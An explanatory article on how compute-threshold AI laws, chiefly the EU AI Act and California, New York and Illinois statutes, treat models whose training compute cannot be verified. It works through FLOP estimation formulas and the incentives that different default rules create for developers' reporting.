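# When an AI model's training compute cannot be verified: fallback rules in compute-threshold regulation and what they lead developers to report

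## How training compute is counted, and why it may be impossible to verify

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Since 2023, governments in Europe, the United States and Asia have used training compute to help decide which models are subject to extra safety duties. A model whose training compute is above a set amount, called the compute threshold, falls into a stricter obligation tier. Its developer may have to test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or publish a safety plan. Developers of models below the threshold have lighter duties or none.

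Usually only the developer has the figure for a model's training compute. A regulator may have no figure, or one it cannot confirm to the accuracy the threshold requires. A fallback rule then determines which tier applies. Few compute-threshold laws contain a clause by that name, but all of them have such a rule in practice, because a model with an unknown figure still ends up in some tier.

### Why laws use compute

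*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the general case for compute thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, which are measured patterns showing that a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. Models with smaller errors tend to be more able, and more able models can do more harm because people can misuse them and more people come to rely on them. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which gives regulators time to act before release, and they cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. By contrast, a model's abilities can't be tested until it is trained, nor its users counted until it is released.

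Heim and Koessler want training compute used as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, with safety measures then depending on what that scrutiny finds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, takes the same position and gives some of the reasons not to rely on compute for more than that. Ability rises less smoothly than prediction error falls. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored near zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires, which has the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. A model just under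 the threshold may therefore be no safer than one just over it, but the law treats the two very differently, so a developer near the threshold has a strong interest in how compute is counted.

### The thresholds in December 2026

Three thresholds are in force, two in the European Union and one in California. New York and Illinois have enacted two more, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Threshold | What lies above it | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
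|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 10^23 FLOP | Sign that the model is general-purpose | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| European Union, 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| California, 10^26 operations | Frontier model | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York, 10^26 operations | Frontier model | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, 10^26 operations | Frontier model | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | No |

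The lower European figure has less legal force than the others because it comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers. Training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, indicates that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. The figure of 10^25 is in the EU's AI Act itself. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

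The American definitions are nearly identical. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out California's definition, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date. California's threshold of 10^26 also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice. Executive Order 14110 set the same threshold federally in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

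South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Lawyers' accounts of the act also mention a training-compute threshold of 10^26. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* lists it as one of several criteria, all of which a model must meet before the safety duties apply.

### Two ways to count

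Compute is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has covered, whereas chip makers advertise speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, so developers run thousands at once.

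There is no agreed standard for measuring the total, but two estimates are in common use. The Commission accepts either, or any other method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent. One works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the training run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for the results of earlier steps. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. H has to be the peak speed for the number format used in training, because chips typically handle 8-bit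 numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The other estimate works from the design of the model, or its architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to run the token forward through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work backward and find out how each parameter should change. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters comes to more, 1.3 × 10^23, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens.

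The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P counts only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of each text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, which is close enough for most purposes.

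An invented model shows how the two estimates compare. It is dense, with 150 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture estimate is

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer used 8,000 chips for 40 days, or 3.456 million seconds. Each had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation was 40 per cent. The hardware estimate is

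8,000 × 3,456,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second answer is 23 per cent higher, and the European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. The estimates can differ without either being a mistake, because the hardware estimate includes everything the chips did during those 40 days, including work repeated after a crash, while the formula counts only the arithmetic that the design calls for. Gaps of this size are normal. Erben and colleagues found an average difference of 1.4-fold across 23 real models for which both estimates were possible. They propose that the law should use the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. For the invented model this gives 9.98 × 10^24, about 0.2 per cent below the threshold.

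The exact method of counting matters for a model between half the threshold and twice the threshold, because an error of a factor of two can put it on the wrong side. The same error changes nothing for a model at a tenth of the threshold or at ten times the threshold, and for those models Heim and Koessler are right that the exact method is not critical. Their reason is that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Even at that rate, a leading developer takes about a year to get from half the threshold to twice the threshold, which is long enough to release several models.

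Outsiders' estimates span a much wider range. Someone who knew the number of chips and the dates of the invented run, but had to guess the utilisation, could get anything from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25. An estimate based on parameters and tokens could be even further off if the outsider didn't know whether the model was dense. If only 15 billion of the 150 billion parameters were active for each token, the architecture estimate would drop to 9.0 × 10^23.

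### Five reasons a figure may be missing or in doubt

Heim and Koessler list outside verification among the advantages of compute. They argue that a company that rents out chips could confirm how much compute a customer's training run used without learning the model's design. In practice, however, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's law, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's voluntary scheme all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. Compute can be unverifiable for several different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

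Sometimes the developer does not know how much compute was used. A company that builds on another company's model may have no idea how much compute went into it. If it buys training text generated by a closed model through an online service, it cannot see the chips that produced the text. A developer may also be asked too early. Months before a run it has only a rough plan, and Erben and colleagues expect a high-confidence estimate only in the last two weeks or so before training begins. Penalizing a developer for not reporting a number it does not have achieves nothing. The developer needs a substitute number it is allowed to use, or an estimation method the regulator will accept.

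Probably more often, the developer knows the figure and has not disclosed it. Training at this scale is so expensive that any major developer keeps careful accounts, as Erben and colleagues observe, but few publish the total. The remedy is a legal power to demand the figure and penalize refusal. The Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

A developer may also disclose only a total, without the data used to calculate it. A reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be accurate, or it may leave out a whole stage of training, and the regulator cannot tell which from the number alone. If developers had to supply the inputs to both formulas, the regulator could redo the calculations and compare the results. However, the inputs come from the same company as the total, and a developer willing to falsify one can adjust the other to match.

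To rule out fraud, a regulator needs evidence from the machines or the people who run them, and access to it is often difficult. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where a European regulator cannot easily reach them. Cloud companies hold records of their customers' work but may refuse to share them, citing confidentiality, and a developer that owns its data centre keeps its own records. Current chips count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and have little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had one. A developer may therefore be willing to prove its figure but have no way to do so. An agreement between governments or an independent auditor on site would help, but without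 either, the regulator has to make its own estimate.

Even complete records do not help when the rules leave unclear which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. That reason has weakened, since Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used about 20 per cent of its compute after pre-training. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In the three American states, it covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the definitions do not mention synthetic data or distillation. For models below the systemic-risk tier, the Commission counts only the operations that directly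 update the parameters, while for the 10^25 threshold it generally counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another, can push a model over the threshold. Suppose another model of the same size wrote five trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best fifth as one trillion of the invented model's 10 trillion training tokens. Writing a token takes only the forward step, at two operations per parameter, so writing all five trillion took 2 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts all of this compute, including the part spent on discarded text. Adding it to the architecture estimate gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.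 If the developer had put all five trillion tokens online, the total for the same model would fall back to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data whether or not it is public, because other developers could reuse it, although they concede that the preamble to the Act supports counting it.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. The attempts can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, since the moves depended on what the program had learned by then and would have been of little use for training a different one. The state definitions include reinforcement learning by name but do not specify whether the attempts belong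 in the total. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, the separate model that does the scoring.

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model towards the smaller model's total. A small model could therefore acquire much of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own count stays far below 10^25.

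The regulator has to decide what counts, because more disclosure will not settle any of these points. Until it decides, two honest developers can report different totals for identical training runs. Erben and colleagues recommend including by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters, with clear criteria for exclusion.

### The possible fallback rules

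When the figure remains unknown or unverifiable, there are six main ways to decide which duties apply.

- A low default leaves the model in the lighter tier until someone shows that it belongs higher, usually by accepting the developer's own figure.
- A high default places the model in the stricter tier until someone shows that it belongs lower, often through a rebuttable presumption, which the law treats as true until the affected party proves otherwise.
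- A substitute value is a fixed number that the law puts in place of the unknown one, so that the comparison with a threshold can go ahead.
- Under a regulator's estimate, an authority works out the figure from whatever evidence it can gather and assigns the tier on that basis.
- An intermediate tier carries some of the stricter duties, for example reporting without a full audit, for as long as the figure is in doubt.
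- A different test sets compute aside and sorts models by something else, such as their measured abilities, their number of users or the developer's revenue.

If a law has no rule for models whose training compute cannot be verified, such a model generally counts as below the threshold, because an authority must show that the model is above it before enforcing the stricter duties.

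## How the choice of default changes what developers report

Developers know in advance how a fallback rule will treat a missing or doubtful figure, so the rule affects what they report and which records they keep. A short calculation shows how. It needs five quantities:

- C is what the stricter duties cost a developer for one AI model.
- F is the fine for a false report.
- p is the chance that the regulator detects a false report and can prove it.
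- e is what it costs a developer to prove its figure.
- q is the share of models with unverifiable figures that are really above the threshold.

In the examples below, C is 20 million euros. All the sums are illustrations, not estimates of what any law costs.

### When a low default makes lying pay

Suppose the regulator accepts each developer's own figure. A developer whose model is below the threshold has no reason to lie. A developer whose model is above it can tell the truth and pay C, or it can report a figure below the threshold. The lie costs nothing if it succeeds. If the regulator catches it, the developer pays the fine and then has to carry out the duties anyway, so the expected cost of lying is p(F + C). The truth costs no more than the lie when

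p(F + C) ≥ C, or p ≥ C / (F + C).

With a fine of 60 million euros, the chance of detection must therefore be at least 20/80, or 25 per cent. With a fine of 15 million, it must be at least 20/35, or about 57 per cent. The European Union's maximum fine is 15 million for smaller companies, whose turnover-based limit does not exceed that amount.

The regulator may also catch the developer only after the developer has withdrawn the model and the duties no longer matter. The developer then never pays C, and the condition becomes pF ≥ C.

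| Fine (million euros) | Detection chance needed if the developer still has to carry out the duties | Detection chance needed if detection comes too late for the duties |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57% | No chance is high enough |
| 60 | 25% | 33% |
| 180 | 10% | 11% |
| 380 | 5% | 5.3% |

With a fine of 15 million and late detection, lying is cheaper than complying even if the developer is certain that the regulator will catch it. In practice, a scandal also drives away customers and staff, which adds to F, and some developers would tell the truth even if lying would save them money. The formula only gives the point at which lying becomes cheaper than complying.

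Proof is the harder part of p, because a regulator might learn that a developer ran 8,000 chips for 40 days and still be unable to show what the chips were used to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that developers could attribute the compute to several models, or say that much of it was wasted or added little to the final model. According to Ansari, no existing regime can confirm that developers have declared all their relevant training runs. For a careful developer, p may well be under 25 per cent.

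Audits raise p, but they cost money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied when to pay for such checks. In the paper, two people share a risk, and one has an uncertain income that the other can see only if someone pays for a check. In the best arrangement, the person with the income pays a fixed sum whenever that income is high enough, and a check takes place only when that person reports a low income and asks to pay less. Ordinary debt works this way, since a lender has little reason to inspect the borrower's books until the borrower defaults. By the same logic, a regulator should audit developers that claim the lighter duties and need not audit a developer that admits its model is above the threshold.

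Townsend also found that random checks can do better than a fixed rule about when to check. With a fine of 60 million euros, auditing a random quarter of the reports below the threshold is enough, provided that every audit uncovers the truth, as Townsend assumed. If an audit exposes a false figure only half the time, the regulator has to audit half the reports. At that rate, a fine of 15 million would be too small even if the regulator audited all of them, because p would be 50 per cent and would have to be 57. If the regulator audited only the reports just under the threshold, a dishonest developer would report a much lower figure.

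### Who can escape a high default

Under a high default, a developer whose model is below the threshold has to prove it or accept the stricter duties. It will pay for proof if the cost of proof, e, is less than the cost of those duties, C. Suppose C is 20 million euros. If proof costs 2 million, the developer saves 18 million by providing it. If proof costs 30 million, the developer is better off accepting duties that should not apply to it. It can also stay out of the market, because a developer that expects to earn 5 million euros from a model in a country will not spend 20 million to offer it there.

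How hard it is to prove that a model is below the threshold depends heavily on how far below it is. At a tenth of the threshold, rough evidence is enough, perhaps just a list of the chips the developer had access to. At 95 per cent of the threshold, the developer needs records accurate to about 5 per cent and a settled rule about which operations count. Logs are easy to save during training but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. The developer may also have to reveal trade secrets to prove its case.

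A high default is therefore most likely to wrongly cover developers that built on someone else's model, trained before they had to keep records, or came close to the threshold. Universities and groups that give their models away are also at risk, since they have no revenue to cover e or C. Large companies with compliance departments are the least likely to have trouble. This conflicts with one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, that they spare small developers.

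Under a high default, a developer above the threshold has to forge evidence to avoid the rules, whereas under a low default it only has to report a false number. If the forgery costs 5 million euros, the expected cost of lying is 5 million plus p(F + C), and a fine of 60 million deters lying once p reaches about 19 per cent, rather than 25 per cent. But if the regulator accepts a signed statement as proof, forgery costs almost nothing and the high default has the same effect as a low one.

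### What silence reveals

When developers can easily prove how much compute they used, a default that assumes high compute can work without wrongly including anyone. The reasoning comes from two papers on sellers and buyers. One of them, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number, and nobody can put a false number on a label. If the label is blank, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. Buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, so the seller does best to state the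 exact number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker takes an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the decision.

Developers would want to hide high compute figures. A regulator as sceptical as the buyers in Grossman's model would therefore treat every silent developer as above the threshold. Every developer below the threshold would then prove its figure, and only those above it would stay silent.

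*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that full disclosure can fail when the decision-maker has only a few options. A regulator assigning obligation tiers has only two. Suppose a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP truthfully states that its model used less than 1.2 × 10^25. If most developers that make this statement are below the 10^25 threshold, a regulator that goes by the average might leave them all in the lighter tier. A written high default prevents this by requiring the stricter tier unless the evidence puts the model below the threshold.

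Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, in which case the seller reports the most favourable items. A regulator that accepts a single estimate is in much the same position. The developer of the invented model described earlier would submit the architecture estimate, which is below the threshold, and leave out the hardware estimate, which is above it.

Both theories assume that the seller has the information and that the buyer knows the seller has it. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested dropping that assumption but did not pursue the idea. Dye studied the problem for company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that managers who know nothing cannot prove it, so managers with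 bad news can keep quiet and appear to know nothing.

The apples show how large the effect can be. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that a share u of sellers never counted. Buyers will pay for an unlabelled box according to what such boxes contain on average. Sellers who counted fewer than that average leave the label blank, and the cut-off t is where the two groups balance:

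u(50 − t) = (1 − u)t² / 200.

Jung and Kwon derived this condition in 1988 from Dye's idea, and Bertomeu and colleagues restate it. The version here uses the apple numbers and assumes no disclosure cost. If half the sellers never counted, t is about 41, so everyone who counted fewer than 41 apples hides the number. If only one seller in ten never counted, t is still about 24. Even a few sellers who never counted therefore make it possible for many who did count to hide low numbers.

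A company that modified another company's model can more believably claim not to know the training compute than one that trained a large model from scratch. A duty to keep records makes this excuse much less useful, because a developer that says it has no figure is then admitting to a breach. The duty does not have this effect for models whose training finished before it took effect.

The cost of proof gives a developer another innocent reason to stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues treat ignorance as the extreme case, an infinite disclosure cost. They also show that when very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that everyone discloses despite the cost. Their data on company earnings forecasts fit disclosure costs that are high on average and vary widely between firms in ways outsiders cannot see. If the cost of proving a compute figure varies as much, a regulator cannot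 conclude from silence alone that a model is above the threshold.

### Defaults designed to force disclosure

Even when silence is ambiguous, a high default can still be useful if its purpose is to make developers produce evidence. Contract law has similar rules, which Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called penalty defaults in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts often fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have wanted, but Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term the parties would not want, so that the better-informed party reveals what it knows before signing.

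In one of their examples, a court applying the American commercial code will supply a reasonable price if a sales contract has none, but will not enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The parties can write down a quantity much more easily than a court can work one out. In another, the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits. After that decision, a miller who would lose an unusual amount from a delay had a reason to tell the carrier beforehand.

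A high default for AI models works on the same principle. The developer can count its operations far more cheaply than the regulator can estimate them, and the threat of stricter duties gives it a reason to count. The rule has no such effect on a developer that cannot prove how much compute it used. A developer that can prove it may still pay C to keep its training methods from rivals. A harsher default persuades more developers to provide proof but does more damage to those that have none.

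An intermediate tier reduces that damage but gives developers less reason to disclose their compute. If the tier's duties cost 5 million euros, a developer with no records loses 5 million instead of 20 million. But a developer above the threshold can now save 15 million by not reporting its compute, and a developer below it will no longer pay for proof that costs more than 5 million.

### Wrongly including or wrongly excluding a model

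When nobody can verify a model's figure, the regulator has to decide which mistake to risk. A low default wrongly excludes the share q of models that are really above the threshold, and the public bears the harm that the duties would have avoided. A high default wrongly includes the remaining share, 1 − q, and each of those developers pays C for nothing. Let H be the harm that the duties avoid for one model above the threshold, minus what the duties cost. The high default is better when

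qH > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (H + C).

If H is 80 million euros, q has to exceed 20 per cent. If H is 380 million, 5 per cent is enough.

H is the least reliable term in this calculation. For the worst accidents, it is a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and people who have thought carefully about both still disagree widely. H also varies by model. A mistake about a model at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP probably does little harm. Most of the benefit of a high default should come from models far above the threshold, which are also the ones outsiders are most likely to recognise without the developer's help.

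The share q depends on the rule itself. Suppose that 100 models have unverified figures, that 10 of them are above the threshold but their developers will not admit it, and that H is 80 million euros. If no developer can prove its figure, a low default costs 10 × 80 = 800 million euros in avoidable harm and a high default costs 90 × 20 = 1,800 million in needless duties, so the low default is better. Now suppose that 80 of the 90 developers below the threshold can prove their figures for 2 million euros each. The high default then costs 160 million for proof and 200 million in needless duties for the 10 developers that have none, or 360 million in all, so it is much better than the low default. Only 20 models remain unproven, and half of them are above the threshold, so q has risen from 10 to 50 per cent.

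Over time, developers' decisions about what evidence to keep would widen this difference. Under a low default, detailed records are useless to a developer below the threshold and a liability to one above it. A regulator would therefore find many unverifiable models, most of them harmless, and might conclude that a high default would be unfair. Yet under a high default, developers that expected to stay below the threshold would save their logs from the first day of training, and fewer of them would end up without proof. This would not help models that are already trained, so a regulator could limit the unfairness by applying the high default only to training runs that start after it announces the rule.

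### Cloud companies, employees, customers and rivals

Other people can expose a false figure too. If three independent sources each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the probability that at least one does, p, is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. That is just high enough for a fine of 60 million euros to deter false reporting.

Cloud companies have some of the best records of training compute. Ansari observes that the American order of 2023 relied on the assumption that they could reliably identify and report relevant training runs. Under a low default, they have little reason to volunteer information. By reporting, a cloud company could lose one of its largest customers and breach its contract, and some of the big cloud companies also own shares in the developers they serve. Under a high default, a developer below the threshold wants its cloud company to confirm its figure. Reporting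 then pleases the customer, but the cloud company may also be tempted to certify too low a total, so it needs to face a penalty of its own. Its records show how many chips ran and for how long, but not necessarily which model they trained. If the developer split the work between several cloud companies, each sees only part of it.

The engineers who ran the training can tell whether the reported total leaves out a stage, which no bill would show. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the possible ways of verifying compute. An employee who reports an omission risks losing their job, their reputation in a small industry and often the value of their shares in the company. Protection against dismissal helps only with the loss of the job. A reward could make up for more of the loss. If the reward were a tenth of the fine, it would be 6 million euros for a 60-million-euro fine,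 but only 1.5 million for a 15-million-euro fine, which may be less than a senior engineer's shares are worth.

Businesses that build products on a model usually know little about its training. They also tend to be worse off if the model moves into the stricter tier, since the developer may raise its price or withdraw it. Under a high default, however, a large customer has a reason to ask for proof of the training compute before signing a contract, because it needs to know that the model will stay on sale.

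Rival developers have the expertise to estimate a competitor's compute. They gain if the competitor has to pay C, and they gain just as much if their accusation is false. An accusation without evidence achieves little under a low default. But if a high default applies whenever someone disputes a figure, a rival could send a letter without evidence and force a competitor to spend 2 million euros on proof, or 20 million if it has none. A regulator can avoid this by treating a rival's complaint as grounds for an audit without shifting the burden of proof. Some rivals will not complain under either default, because they could not defend their own figures if the competitor complained in return.

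### Stopping just below the threshold, and not measuring

A developer can avoid the stricter duties without reporting anything false. If it had planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it can stop at 9.9 × 10^24. This saves C, so the developer will stop early unless the last tenth of the compute is worth more than 20 million euros to it. It can also change how it trains. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the example of paying people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute, instead of generating it by machine, which is cheap but uses a lot. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could fine-tune an existing model instead of training a larger one from scratch. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also lists such gaming as a possible consequence of compute thresholds. Cohere has an interest in the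 matter because it develops language models, but the incentive exists whenever C is large.

Developers have an incentive to stop training below the threshold under both defaults. A high default may lead them to stop earlier, perhaps at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, where ordinary records are enough to prove the figure. Under a low default, reports may cluster just below the threshold, and the regulator cannot tell from the numbers which developers stopped early and which chose a low estimate. A developer using a method that is accurate to within 30 per cent could report a true total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.8 × 10^24.

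The developer may also prefer not to measure at all. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its model is above the threshold. The detection chance is 10 per cent and the fine for a knowingly false figure is 60 million euros, but a developer that never measured pays only 5 million if the regulator later shows that the model was above. Under a low default, it has three choices:

- Measuring and reporting honestly costs 0.6 × 20 = 12 million euros on average.
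- Measuring, and lying if the figure is too high, costs 0.6 × 0.1 × (60 + 20) = 4.8 million.
- Leaving the figure blank costs 0.6 × 0.1 × (5 + 20) = 1.5 million.

Not measuring is by far the cheapest option. Under a high default, however, leaving the figure blank costs 20 million euros for certain. Measuring and reporting honestly costs 12 million plus a 40 per cent chance of paying another 2 million for proof, or 12.8 million on average, so the developer measures.

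A regulator with a low default can get part of the same effect by fining developers that have no records, whichever side of the threshold their models are on. The fine need not be enormous, because the regulator can detect the breach by asking for the records. A developer could still measure its compute and lie about it, which only a higher p or a larger F will discourage. Bills can help raise p. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that when a developer buys services from another company, the exact compute may be unavailable, but the cost is clear and an auditor can check it. The paper therefore recommends a separate cost threshold, so that exceeding either threshold triggers the duties.

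## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable models unless its provider proves otherwise. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act makes no presumption about how much compute was used, so when the figure is missing or in doubt, the model stays in the less regulated tier until the European Commission, which enforces these rules, shows that it belongs in the stricter one.

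### What the law presumes

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model enters the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because this is difficult to test, Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

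Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers in the stricter tier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce their models' risks, and report serious incidents.

The presumption applies only if someone has established that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission then doesn't have to test the model to show that it is highly capable. But a provider does not trigger the presumption by refusing to reveal its compute.

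According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model legally enters the stricter tier as soon as it meets the condition, without an official decision. A provider that passes 10^25 FLOP and carries on as before is already in breach of its duties, but the Commission needs evidence of the model's training compute to enforce them.

### The notice and the estimate before training

Article 52(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, because they reserve chips well before a large training run. A provider that decides on a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March must therefore notify by 15 March, even if training lasts until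 July.

If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. (Companies that modify someone else's model follow a separate rule.) For example, if a provider uses 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the main training run, releases the model, and then adds 9 × 10^23 FLOP over a year of further training, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission.

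Erben and colleagues propose that the duty to notify should begin when a developer commits resources to pre-training. They also ask for more clarity about how certain the developer must be that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines are vague on that point, since a notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold.

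In the notice, the Commission asks for the model's training compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. It does not ask for chip logs or cloud bills. Providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

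The Commission therefore receives figures only from providers that say they are above the threshold. Townsend's reasoning implies that a regulator should audit the developers that claim the lighter duties. In the EU, those developers do not have to file that claim, so the Commission has no set of low reports from which to audit a random quarter.

The Commission can ask a provider for a model's technical documentation, which must include the compute used for training under Annex XI to the Act. But providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation, on certain conditions, unless the model is in the stricter tier. The exemption therefore depends on the compute figure that the documentation would have recorded. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission still expects every provider to document its compute estimate and the assumptions behind it.

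### What a 30 per cent margin leaves open

The Commission's 30 per cent margin is a share of the reported estimate, so the true total can lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times that estimate. For an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the range is 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. An honest provider can therefore estimate a model's compute at 20 per cent below the threshold when the true total is above it.

| Estimate (FLOP) | Lowest true total | Highest true total | Correct tier | Does the provider notify? |
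|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | Lighter | No |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Could be either | No |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 | Could be either | No |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 | Could be either | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | Stricter, unless rebutted | Yes |

Estimates between 10^25 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, and 10^25 cannot show that a model is below the threshold. Estimates between 10^25 and 10^25 / 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25, cannot show that it is above. (The earlier example of a developer reporting 1.4 × 10^25 as 9.8 × 10^24 took the margin as a share of the true total. By the Commission's wording, the largest total that an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 can honestly describe is 1.27 × 10^25.)

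The European Commission's guidelines have no rule for an estimate whose margin of error crosses the threshold. The estimated value alone determines whether the provider is to notify (at or above the threshold) or monitor (below it). On this reading, a model estimated at 9.9 × 10^24 operations is in the lighter tier for now, however wide the margin.

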